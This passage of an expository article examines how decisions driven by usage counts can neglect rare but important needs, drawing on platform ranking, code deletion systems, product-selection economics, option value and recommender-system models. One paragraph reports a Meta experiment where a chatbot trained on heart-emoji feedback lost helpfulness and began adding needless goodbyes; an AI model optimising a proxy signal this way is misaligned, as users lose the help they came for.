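# Optimizing on usage signals and the neglect of rare but important needs

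## What usage counts measure and what they miss

A usage signal is any count of what people do with a service: clicks, minutes watched, sales, page loads, daily users. Companies, public bodies and AI developers use these counts to decide where to direct money and attention. Counts cost little to collect, arrive every day, and record what people did, which is often a better guide than what they say they would do. But a count gives every use the same weight. Opening a banking app out of boredom adds one to the total, and so does opening it to freeze a stolen card. An organisation that cuts whatever scores lowest may therefore cut things that few people use but that those few cannot easily do without. It is an open question whether this happens occasionally by bad luck or predictably.

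### Showing, keeping, improving

Usage signals guide three decisions, and the most visible is what to show. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with people from seven such platforms. For each post, a model estimates the probability that a particular user will click, like or comment. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The feed code that X published in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted probability of engagement, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* in the trade publication PPC Land.

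Platforms prefer behavioural data to star ratings because, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), it is more plentiful and has no ambiguous scale. In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks alone to clicks plus watch time, and one explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails. A more recent system, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), aims at long-term value to the user and estimates it from saves, long clicks and further browsing. These signals improve on clicks alone, but they are still counts of usage. Ranking doesn't delete items, but an item that is never shown to anyone is not much more useful than a deleted one.

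Usage signals also influence pruning, the removal of features, items or parts of a model, often because people use them little. On Google's testing blog, Norman (2023) describes Sensenmann, a system that logs every run of the company's internal programs and proposes deleting those that nobody has run for a long time. At the time, it was proposing more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Norman writes that "the only real way to know if programs are useful" is to check whether anyone runs them. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) reports that a similar system at the company removed 12.8 million types of stored data in a year.

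Both systems mostly look for things with no recorded use, which is much safer than removing things with low use. The riskier step is the earlier decision to switch a feature off. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) says features grow old "and eventually their usage drops enough to merit switching them off", but somebody may still need them at that point.

The remaining decision is what to improve or, for an AI system, what to train on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) stressed gains in writing, coding and health, three of ChatGPT's "most common uses". Meta has gone further and trained a chatbot directly on a usage signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in emotional exchanges, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers trained a model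 to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, a light weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A heavier weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered the score by 16%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already common. The heavily weighted version also started saying goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The experiment didn't measure rare needs directly, but it shows improvement concentrated in the uses that produce the signal, while a quality the signal doesn't record declined.

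### Engagement, need and value

Engagement here means usage signals that a platform adds up and tries to raise. Cunningham and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an action that a user takes on an item, and distinguish it from retention, the user's choice to come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It gives formulas for two measures of engagement, both calculated over one week. Breadth is the share of periods in which each user engaged at all, averaged over all users. Depth is total activity divided by the number of active users.

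Neither formula has a term for how much a use mattered. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that behaviour is a good stand-in for what users want, need or value. Sometimes behaviour suggests the opposite of what users want. Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, at Google, warned in *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010) that a rise in page views may mean that people like a feature, or that a confusing design has them clicking around to find a way out.

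A rare but important need arises for few people or on few occasions, but meeting it is worth a lot each time. *Evaluating Procedure Videos to Support Clinical Nurses With Rare Procedures* uses the term "High Acuity, Low Occurrence" for a similar category in medicine, infrequent events that threaten sight, limb or life. One example is putting a breathing tube into a child, which is needed in 0.6 to 3.3 cases per thousand in emergency departments, according to *Mastering Pediatric Airway Skills*. Emergency doctors still train for it, though a hospital that set its training hours by frequency would drop it.

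The third definition, value over the next best alternative, matters most here. It is what a user loses when a service goes, after switching to the best substitute left. It can be estimated by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this for AI chatbots with representative samples of American adults. In March 2026 the mean answer was $124.50 for a month without them and the median was $11.40. So a minority values these tools very highly, while half would give them up for a month for $11.40 or less, and a count of monthly users doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

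The answer depends on what people give up. The survey question in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* covers "all AI tools", so respondents could fall back on a search engine or a colleague but not on a rival chatbot. The sums would presumably be much smaller for the loss of a single chatbot.

A heavily used product can even have negative value. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. The students gained from both platforms on the standard measure. But the total turned negative once the researchers counted the harm that a platform does to people who stay off it, and active users would have preferred a world without the platform.

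### Two features

Suppose feature A is a small convenience that 200,000 people use every day, and feature B is a recovery tool that 1,000 people use once a year. Assume for now that neither has a substitute.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses per person per year | 365 | 1 |
| Uses per year | 73,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Value per use | $0.01 | $2,000 |
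| Value per year | $730,000 | $2,000,000 |

A is used 73,000 times as often as B but has only 200 times as many users over a whole year. B trails A on any count of uses or users, yet its total value is nearly three times A's.

Short tests make B even harder to detect. Nie and colleagues typically give each arm of an experiment 10% of the traffic for a week. If B's uses are spread evenly over the year, an arm of that size would contain about two of them, worth roughly $3,800 in total, and 140,000 uses of A, worth roughly $1,400 in total. An analyst who removed B from one arm would see no change distinguishable from noise.

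It may still be right to cut B. Suppose it costs $3 million a year to keep and its users gain $2 million. That is a net loss of $1 million a year, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Low use matters here because the cost is fixed, meaning it does not depend on how many people use the service. Spread over 1,000 uses, $3 million comes to $3,000 per use.

Or suppose a substitute exists, worth $1,900 a use. B is then worth only $100 more a use, or $100,000 a year. If B costs $500,000 a year to run and the substitute costs $300,000, keeping B leaves a surplus of $1.5 million a year and switching leaves $1.6 million. Switching is better only if it saves more than the $100,000 a year in value that users lose.

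Both cases follow from one rule. Let *n* be the number of users, *f* the uses per person per year, *v* the value of a use, *s* the value of the best substitute and *c* the extra yearly cost of keeping the feature. Keeping it makes sense when

*n* × *f* × (*v* − *s*) > *c*

A usage signal measures only the number of users multiplied by the average uses per person (*n* × *f*). Valuing a feature by its benefit over the alternative can count against popular features too, since a heavily used shortcut is worth almost nothing extra if another does the same job equally well. This rule also omits option value, which is what a service is worth to people who may never use it but want it available in case they need it.

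The value of *s* deserves some suspicion in practice, because a substitute counts only if people find it and manage to use it. Someone who needs B once a year may not discover that it is gone until they need it, when they have no time to look for the replacement.

### A share of whom?

Organisations seldom look at raw counts alone. Rodden and colleagues advise against it because raw counts rise as the user base grows, and they recommend ratios, percentages or averages per user instead. These measures adjust for growth but introduce another problem, because every percentage needs a denominator, the group it is a share of.

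Suppose a bank with 10 million customers has so far offered 200,000 of them a feature that reads statements aloud. Of those 200,000, 2,500 cannot read the screen, and 2,000 of these people are the only ones who use the feature. They make up 0.02% of all customers, 1% of the customers who have the feature, and 80% of those who have it and need it.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% shows that the feature works. The 1% measures uptake where the feature is available. The 0.02% reflects both demand and the bank's decision to offer the feature to one customer in fifty. If everyone had received it, with the same pattern of need and use, the figure would be 1%. The 0.02% would also halve if the bank grew to 20 million customers and kept the same 2,000 users, even though nobody had lost interest.

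The share of all users who use a feature is the least informative figure and the easiest to get. Telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, provides it immediately. It also provides the share among users who were offered the feature, if the maker tracked the rollout. But telemetry usually doesn't record who needs the feature. To find out, the bank would have to ask its customers or use outside statistics on sight loss, and a team that is removing old features has little reason to do either.

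High use among the people who need a feature is not enough reason to keep it, because the need might be trivial or the cost enormous. But it is a reason to reject the argument that the feature should be cut because hardly anyone wants it.

### Three claims to test

The charge that usage signals lead to the neglect of rare but important needs contains three claims, and each could fail separately.

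Usage-driven decisions can remove little-used things, but organisations also remove things because of cost, security or a change of strategy and then cite low use as a justification. They also sometimes protect little-used things. For example, Nie and colleagues let no single chat character supply more than 3% of the training conversations, however popular it is, so that less popular characters keep some influence.

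The second claim is that valuable things are among the losses often enough to foresee. Anecdotes prove little here, because an organisation that removes thousands of items will eventually remove something valuable even if its method is excellent. The claim depends on how often this happens and how serious the losses are. A low count is a decent guide to what can be removed if people mostly value what they use often, but mistakes will be common if frequency and value have little to do with each other. It can also be foreseeable that a programme of cuts will remove something valuable, even when nobody could have predicted which feature it would be.

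The third claim, that nothing else in the decision catches the needs that counts miss, is the easiest to doubt, because most organisations look at more than counts. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report also survey users about individual items, though at one platform the predicted answers correlate at only about 0.2 with the actual ones. Among the app developers in *Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2024), 87.2% consider user feedback at least sometimes before they remove a feature. Norman mentions a blocklist for programs that should be kept even without recorded use. Before Google Maps dropped one of its two kinds of search box, the team tested the substitute directly by comparing error rates, and found that people coped with it.

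How well such checks work for rare needs depends on timing. Meta gives notice before deleting unused data and then blocks access for a while, so that anyone who still depends on the data will find out, but it does not wait for an engineer's approval. A 30-day block on feature B would interrupt about 82 of its 1,000 yearly uses, and at $2,000 a use, some of the affected users would surely complain. A need that one person has once a year would have about a one-in-twelve chance of arising during the block.

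Economic theory, mathematical models and experiments are mainly relevant to the first two claims, because they show when relying on usage counts alone leads to removal and what tends to be removed. Market data and records of past removals help establish how often the things removed were valuable. Case reports, including those where the removal was justified, show what the other checks caught.

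## Economic theory: when small groups go unserved

Economists studied a version of this problem long before software collected telemetry. They asked which products a market will offer when each one has a fixed cost. Without fixed costs, a seller can serve even a single customer who pays for the product. A fixed cost means someone has to decide whether enough people want the product to justify the expense, and the answer can depend on whether they consider the seller's revenue or the product's value to customers.

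### Revenue and value

The American economist Michael Spence analysed the difference in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976). Suppose a product has a fixed cost *F* and a running cost *m* for each person served, and that *q* people buy it at a price *p*. A seller will offer it only if there is some price at which

(*p* − *m*) × *q* ≥ *F*

Society gains from the product if

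Σ (*v* − *m*) ≥ *F*

Here *v* is the most a person would pay, taking substitutes into account, and Σ sums over everyone whose *v* is more than *m*.

Buyers never pay more than a product is worth to them, so the seller's gain before fixed costs can't exceed society's. It is usually smaller, mostly because of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. If the fixed cost is more than the seller's gain but less than society's, nobody sells the product even though it is worth having.

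Suppose 10 people would pay $1,000 for a product, 90 would pay $100, the fixed cost is $12,000 and the running cost is zero. The seller would take in $10,000 whether it charged $1,000 and sold to 10 people or charged $100 and sold to all 100, and no other single price would bring in more. Because that doesn't cover the fixed cost, the seller doesn't offer the product, although it is worth $19,000 to buyers in total and would leave society $7,000 better off.

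It is tempting to blame the small number of keen buyers, but that isn't quite right. Here is the same product beside two others with the same fixed cost:

| What people would pay | Total value | Most that a single price brings in | Offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 would pay $1,000, 90 would pay $100 | $19,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 100 would pay $130 | $13,000 | $13,000 | Yes |
| 10 would pay $1,300 | $13,000 | $13,000 | Yes |

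A seller can serve ten people profitably if all ten will pay a high price. But when a product is worth a lot to some users and little to the rest, no single price captures much of the value from both groups. As a result, the most valuable product can be the only one that isn't sold.

Charging people different prices would solve this, and the prices wouldn't have to match each person's valuation exactly. Charging each of the 10 people $300 and each of the 90 people $100 would bring in exactly $12,000. But the seller must be able to tell the two groups apart, or design a premium version that only the first group will buy.

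Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar result in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977). They argued that market supply depends on profit, while a social optimum also takes consumer surplus into account. They found a bias against goods for which demand hardly falls as the price rises, which in their model are the goods that a few people want intensely. This was not obvious in advance, because sellers can charge well above running costs for such goods, which favours them, but the goods also leave a lot of surplus with buyers. For example, they expected the market to undersupply opera relative to football matches. They also found a bias against products with high fixed costs and low running costs, which describes most software.

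The argument for subsidising opera assumes that the distribution of income is already right. If it isn't, willingness to pay is a questionable measure of need. A rich person may pay more for a whim than a poor person can pay for a necessity, whereas a count of users at least gives them equal weight.

### What a free service can't see

In other ways, a user count contains less information than a price. If a free service offered the three products in the table and recorded only the number of users, the first two would tie at 100 and the third would come last with 10. But the second and third have the same total value, and the first is worth $6,000 more than either.

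A seller doesn't see valuations directly either, but someone who pays $100 values the product at $100 or more, and testing a price of $1,000 would reveal the 10 buyers who value it most. The provider of a free service learns only that each use was worth the user's time and effort.

Commercial radio is the classic case of a business that gives its product away and earns money by the head. In the simplest models, advertisers pay a fixed amount *r* for each listener, so a station covers its costs when

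*r* × listeners ≥ *F*

This condition ignores what the programme is worth to listeners. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 1999) illustrates the consequence with a market in which three quarters of the audience like country music and one quarter like talk. If there are 1,000 listeners and one existing country station, a second country station would get half of the 750 country fans, or 375 people, while a talk station would get 250. So the next entrant plays country music. The talk listeners go unserved if they don't bring in enough advertising to pay for a station, even when the station would be worth more to them than it costs.

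Economists had been making this argument for decades. Spence and Owen's *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (1977) is usually cited for the claim that specialised programmes tend not to be made. *Race and radio* (2001) adds that listeners benefit from living near others with similar tastes, because larger markets support more programming. Black and white Americans prefer substantially different content, so a larger white audience does little for black listeners.

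Anderson and Coate find these conclusions appealing but don't fully trust them, because the older models fix both the amount of advertising and its price. The price matters in the radio example, because talk would be the better choice for the entrant if advertisers would pay more than one and a half times as much to reach a talk listener. A small audience can therefore be served because advertisers value it highly, which may be unrelated to how much it needs the programme.

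In their own model, where stations choose how many advertisements to carry, Anderson and Coate find that the market may supply too little programming or too much, and that letting stations charge viewers may reduce total welfare. Prices provide more information than counts do, but charging also excludes people. In the $12,000 example, if the fixed cost were $9,000, a seller could profit by charging $1,000, but this would exclude 90 people whom it would have cost nothing to serve.

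### Hospitals, parks and people who never come

So far the value of a product has come entirely from the people who use it. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that people who don't use it may value it too. He imagined a privately owned park with something irreplaceable in it, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue still doesn't cover the costs, the standard advice is to close the park. But other people, including some who will never visit, would pay something now to keep the option of visiting later, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod called their willingness to pay "option demand" and gave hospitals and urban transport as further examples.

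*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces the debate that followed Weisbrod's argument. It reports that Weisbrod thought option demand existed for all goods but was significant only under certain conditions. People must buy the good rarely and unpredictably, they must be unable to store it, and restarting production after a stop must be very expensive. Option demand also does not always call for a subsidy. If paying visitors cover the costs, the park stays open and everyone else keeps the option for free. If costs exceed the value to visitors and potential visitors combined, the park should close.

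Emergency services fit the conditions well. *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences* points out that people can't predict their demand for firefighters without knowing whether their house will burn down. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, each with a 1% chance per year of needing its emergency department, and that a visit is worth $5,000 more than a trip to the next town. The department can expect 100 visits a year, worth $500,000, or $50 per resident. But people who dislike risk might pay $60 a year for guaranteed access, or $600,000 in total. If the department costs $550,000 a year, a town that counts only the value of the visits would reject it, even though residents would pay enough in advance to fund it.

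Millard Long, replying to Weisbrod in 1967, called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". In the example, $50 of the $60 is the ordinary benefit of treatment multiplied by the chance of needing it. An analyst who added $600,000 of option value to $500,000 of benefits from visits would count most of the option value twice. Long also thought that option value depended on the lack of a good substitute, not on infrequent purchase. A hospital next door to an equally good one has little option value, however rarely people need either.

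The debate then narrowed to the remaining $10, the premium for certainty. Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the $10 to an insurance premium. In 1971, Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that the premium was always positive for people who dislike risk, but a year later Richard Schmalensee showed that it could be negative.

Someone who goes skiing only in years when business is good would have to pay for guaranteed access to the slopes every year, including bad years when money is tight. That adds to the person's risk, so they may be willing to pay less than the average benefit, which would make the premium negative. An emergency department reduces risk, because people benefit from it when things have gone badly. Whether the premium is positive or negative therefore depends on when the need arises, and for many rare but important needs it is probably positive.

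Schmalensee concluded that analysts should use expected consumer surplus ($500,000 in the example) and accept that it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Peter Bohm replied that nobody knows each person's chance of needing a service, so it may be more practical to find out what people would pay for access.

Weisbrod's original argument also contained a mistake. Krashinsky (1987) notes in *Option Demand Revisited* that an option to buy is worth nothing if the seller will charge the buyer the full value of the purchase. Residents wouldn't pay for access to an emergency department that would then charge them the full $5,000 benefit. But real sellers can't set prices that precisely, and people can often benefit from an option without paying for it. An emergency department that treats everyone, for example, can't easily sell memberships. Krashinsky therefore keeps the concept but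 rejects part of Weisbrod's reasoning.

The dispute over the premium matters little for organisations that rely on usage signals. Both sides count the $500,000, whereas a usage report shows 100 visits. A rare enough need may not appear in the report at all. A flood shelter with a 2% chance of being needed in any year has about a 90% chance of going unused for five years in a row. Usage counts from those five years would not show the shelter's expected benefit, even though it was there the whole time.

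### Closures that are hard to undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a separate reason to hesitate before a permanent or nearly permanent closure. They considered whether to develop wild land, where mistaken development is much harder to correct than mistaken preservation. Unlike the premium for certainty, their argument holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

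Suppose a service costs $100,000 a year and can run for at most two more years. It is equally likely to be worth $140,000 a year or $40,000 a year, and after one year its manager will know which. The average value is $90,000 a year, so committing to both years has an expected loss of $20,000, while closing the service now has no gain or loss. The manager can also run it for one year and continue only if it proves to be worth $140,000 a year. The first year has an expected loss of $10,000. The second has a one-in-two chance of gaining $40,000, so its expected gain is $20,000. Waiting a year to decide is therefore better than closing the service now by an expected $10,000.

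If reopening were free, it would be best to close now and reopen if the service proved valuable, for an expected gain of $20,000. Waiting is better only if reopening would cost more than $20,000. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, which a manager can often estimate. Restoring deleted code from an archive may take an afternoon, but rebuilding a specialist team or a dismantled phone box is much harder.

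The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The name is unfortunate because the idea is distinct from Weisbrod's option value. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, though the chance to learn is easy to overlook. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead.

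Low-use services often don't meet that assumption. From another year of telemetry, a manager would learn how many people used a service, which the manager already knew, and little about what it was worth to them. Waiting a year without learning anything costs another $10,000. Delay makes sense if someone uses the time to ask the users, or to try closing a few branches out of forty and observe the effects.

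Irreversibility does not always favour keeping things. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment is also hard to recover. The theory of business investment applies similar reasoning, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how that theory relates to option value in environmental economics. If keeping a rarely used clinic open requires building a new wing, the construction is also irreversible, and there may be a good case for waiting.

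### Too many of the same thing

Economists have worried at least as much that markets offer too many products as that they offer too few. Dixit and Stiglitz wrote partly to challenge the belief that there are too many, and their results give it little support. In their central case, all products in an industry are equally good substitutes for one another and have the same costs. The market then offers exactly the number that would be best if no product could run at a loss, and fewer than would be best if the state could cover losses. Under other assumptions the market can offer too many or too few, though they suspect that too few is more common.

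Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, give a stronger argument that too many firms enter a market. A new firm earns money partly by taking customers from existing firms, which they call business stealing. Those sales are income for the new firm but mostly not a gain for society, because the customers already had the product. If the new firm relies on those sales to cover its fixed cost, society bears a second fixed cost for very little benefit.

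In their example, all firms sell an identical product and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Seven firms enter when three would be best for society, thirteen when five would be best, and twenty-six when eight would be best. The losses are smaller than one might expect from so many extra firms, at 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8%, respectively, of the value that the market could create before fixed costs.

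When products differ, another effect pulls the other way. The gain to society from one more product is then roughly

its profit − the value of the sales its rivals lose, net of their running costs + the benefit of variety that it can't charge for

With identical products, the last term is zero and free entry tends to bring in too many firms. The middle term is close to zero for a product unlike anything else on sale, and the danger is that nobody offers it. Mankiw and Whinston show that the result for products between these extremes depends on the details of demand, so theory alone can't determine whether a market has too much variety overall. Determining that requires measurement, such as the estimates of what readers gain from the wider choice in online bookshops.

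A market can also offer more than the majority needs while neglecting a minority, as in the radio market with two country stations and no talk station. An organisation that responds to usage signals by building a fifth version of its most popular feature and dropping its only screen reader would be making both mistakes, and neither would show in its total number of features.

### When theory predicts neglect

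The prediction of neglect depends on a fixed cost that is large compared with what the provider can collect from the people who need the service. The service must also be worth more than it costs and have no close substitute, since otherwise closing it would be right. Under these conditions, neglect is especially likely when the value of a use varies widely but the provider earns about the same from each one, as it does from advertising. Unpredictable need makes neglect even more likely, because most of the people a closure would hurt aren't current users and have no reason to object. The damage is greatest when reopening is expensive.

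Economic theory doesn't predict that a group will be neglected just because it is small. Ten people who will each pay $1,300 get their product, and so do groups whose members can be charged different prices, raise a subscription among themselves or obtain a subsidy. Small groups are also more likely to be served when fixed costs are low. When fixed costs are high, as in drug development, market size affects which medicines companies develop. A service that mostly duplicates others is more likely to be oversupplied than neglected, so cutting the least used copy may be an improvement.

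A free service can make a much larger mistake than a seller when deciding what to offer. With straight-line demand, a monopolist charging a single price can collect two thirds of the value of what it sells, after running costs. It leaves out a worthwhile product only if the fixed cost is between two thirds of that value and all of it, so the loss can't exceed half of the fixed cost. A free service that earns two cents per use has no such limit. It could drop something worth a hundred times its cost without any sign of the mistake in its accounts or usage figures.

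## Mathematical models of systems that learn from use

In the economic theory of product choice, a seller or broadcaster decides once whether to offer something. A recommender system selects what to show each time someone opens the app, based on people's past choices. This could help people with unusual tastes, because the system can identify them and show them different things at almost no extra cost, but it could also hurt them if the system learns mainly from everyone else. Researchers have modelled both possibilities, and their conclusions depend on a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

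### Why a platform might never show niche items

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items in each round, of which the user picks one or neither. A popular item has the same value for everyone, say 1. A niche item is worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a fraction *p* of users and −1 to the rest, and picking neither is worth 0. If 1% of users love niche items, for example, each niche item is worth 99 to them. Averaged over all users, a niche item is worth 0, whatever *p* is.

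The model also adds a random amount to each option in each round, to represent mood and circumstance, and the user picks the option with the highest total. With the usual distribution for such models, a user who sees items worth *a* and *b* picks one of them with probability

(eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

and gets an average utility, or value to the user, of ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ). With *p* at 1%, this gives:

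| What the user sees | Chance of picking something | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each, for someone who dislikes niche items | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each, for a niche lover | Almost 100% | 99 |

The platform can't identify niche lovers in advance without showing niche items to people who mostly dislike them, which lowers those people's engagement by 9 percentage points. When it finds a niche lover, that person's utility rises by about 97, but their engagement rises by only 15.5 points, because engagement is the share of the time a person picks something and can't exceed 100%.

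Theorem 1 follows from this ceiling. For any value of the popular item and any discount factor, there is a threshold for *p* below which a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each round relative to the one before. At 0.99, each round counts 1% less than the last, so all rounds together count as much as 100 rounds at full weight.

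The theorem doesn't give the threshold, but its proof allows an estimate. With a popular value of 1, the threshold is between 5% and 6% of users at a discount factor of 0.9, about 0.6% at 0.99 and about 0.06% at 0.999. So even a platform that optimizes only for engagement will look for niche lovers if it puts enough weight on future engagement. At a discount factor of 0.99, it will do so if they make up more than about 0.6% of users.

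The proposed alternative, PEAR, starts with a trial in which every user sees one popular and one niche item. It estimates the probability that the user is a niche lover, beginning at *p*. The estimate rises when the user picks the niche item and falls otherwise. The trial continues with one item of each type until the estimate drops below *p*, then PEAR switches to two popular items. Niche lovers pick the niche item nearly every time, so one refusal is usually enough to end the trial. Other users pick it about 9% of the time, so their trial lasts 1.1 rounds on average.

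At a discount factor of 0.99 and with *p* close to zero, PEAR lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%, compared with never showing niche items. The engagement loss is small because most users' trials take up about one round in a hundred. A platform that optimized only for the current round would lose 10.6% of its engagement and raise utility by 29.3%.

Two popular items give each user ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86 per round. Niche lovers gain about (1 − *p*)/*p* each and make up a fraction *p* of users, so they raise the average by about 1 − *p*. When *p* is small, this is close to 1, an increase of about 53.7%. The trial slightly lowers the other users' average, which reduces the overall gain by about 0.3 percentage points to 53.4%.

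### Does value grow as groups shrink?

The gain stays near 54% for tiny groups only because, by assumption, each person who loves niche items values them more as the group shrinks. If the group halves, each member values a niche item about twice as much. Suppose instead that a niche item is always worth 5 to each person who loves it, however many there are. The table below shows how much average utility would then rise if the platform knew everyone's taste and could skip the trial.

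| Share who love niche items | Gain if the value is (1 − *p*)/*p* | Gain if the value is always 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 17% |
| 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 0.17% |

With a fixed value and niche lovers making up 0.1% of users, the gain is smaller than the loss from the trial, so PEAR would leave users slightly worse off on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, an engagement-maximising platform neglects niche lovers only when they are fewer than about 0.6% of users, so with a fixed value of 5 the neglect reduces total utility by at most about 1%. Each neglected niche lover still loses nearly two thirds of the utility they could have had.

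Besbes and colleagues also tested a smoother distribution of niche values, using a version of the trial that doesn't require knowing *p* in advance. When few users valued niche items positively, the trial again reduced engagement only slightly and raised utility substantially. But this test also held the average niche value at zero, so it doesn't show what happens when value per person stops growing.

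There is no general reason to expect value to rise this way. A band with 500 listeners probably doesn't give each of them a hundred times as much pleasure as a band with 50,000. Very high values are more plausible for a screen reader or a way to freeze a stolen card, but that is because the stakes are high, not because few people use them. The model shows how much a platform could lose if small groups have very intense needs, but not whether they do.

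The model also covers only one kind of rarity, in which a few users, the niche lovers, want niche items in every round. Many important needs are common to most people but arise once a year or less. PEAR would offer a recovery tool when the user had no use for it, and stop offering it after the user ignored it.

### Guessing from similar users

The trial sacrifices little engagement when there is only one kind of niche item. With 100 kinds, each loved by a different small group, trying them one after another would take about 110 rounds and reduce engagement by roughly 7% at a discount factor of 0.99. Users may also lose patience before the trials end. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point beyond which more unfamiliar content no longer helps a user, and reports that people with short histories, about whom a system has the least data, reach it earlier.

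Many platforms guess a user's tastes from those of similar users. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, show how this can fail even when the goal is to show each user their favourite item. The system they model uses a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Because it can't explore every combination of user and item, it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table.

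Suppose 900 users each give one popular item a rating of 1, and 25 others each give one niche item a rating of 1. The strength of each rating pattern is the rating multiplied by the square root of the number of users, so it is 30 for the popular item and 5 for the niche item. If the system drops every pattern weaker than 10, it has no information left about what the 25 like, and it shows them the popular item. Ratings above 2 from those 25 users would keep the niche pattern, but this requires a signal that records how strongly users like an item, which clicks do not.

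Some users already try to remedy this neglect by deliberately engaging with content they think the system is suppressing. In the paper's survey of 100 platform users, 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds. The paper's model shows that majority users can rescue a niche item by boosting it, provided they don't boost it so much that the system misclassifies them as niche fans. In a simulation on data from the book site Goodreads, such a boost improved recommendations for the targeted niche readers and had very little effect on overall accuracy. However, the simulation assumed a high participation rate, with 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books taking part.

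Better technology may also help, without any protest. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models a system that either identifies a user's favourite title or falls back on a superstar, one of the most popular titles. Some users who don't want the superstar watch nothing. As the system gets better at identifying favourites, it shows fewer people a superstar they don't want, and engagement rises. In this model, a platform that pursues engagement moves away from the biggest hits, whereas under Theorem 1 it shows only those hits.

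The benefit doesn't reach everyone. A title's extra recommendations equal the share of users who rank it first multiplied by the increase in the chance of identifying them. If 10% of users prefer a moderately popular title and the chance rises by 5 percentage points, an extra 0.5% of users will see it. If 0.1% prefer an obscure title, even a rise of 20 points adds only 0.02%. The authors assume that moderately popular titles gain most, and support this with a separate model of how a system learns from limited data. A trial on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers also matched this pattern, with the least popular titles gaining very little.

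### When more use means less value

These models assume that people choose what is best for them at the moment of choice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

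In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and only the deliberate side's preferences count as utility. Suppose the deliberate side wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each. It then wants to leave, but after each item the impulsive side may carry on to the next, and every extra item subtracts 1 for lost time. If the impulsive side never carries on, the session lasts 10 items on average and is worth 10. If it carries on 80% of the time, the session lasts 14 items on average and is worth 6. At 91%, the session lasts about 20 items and is worth almost nothing. At a slightly higher percentage, the user would be better off staying away, and so quits.

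If a platform measured only session length, its results would appear to improve steadily until the user left. Longer sessions can also result from better content, but the platform can't determine from session length alone whether they do. When session length overstates the value of popular content, rare uses look like even better candidates for removal.

### When badly served users leave

In most of the models above, users keep coming back however badly the system serves them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, let them leave. In each round, the system trains on data from its current users to make its loss, a measure of its errors, as small as possible on average. The expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

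λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) × ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ

Here λₖ(*t*) is the group's current number of users, *R*ₖ is its average loss, ν(*R*ₖ) is the share who stay and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as the loss rises. A group that shrinks has less influence on the average, so the next version of the system serves it worse, and more of its members leave.

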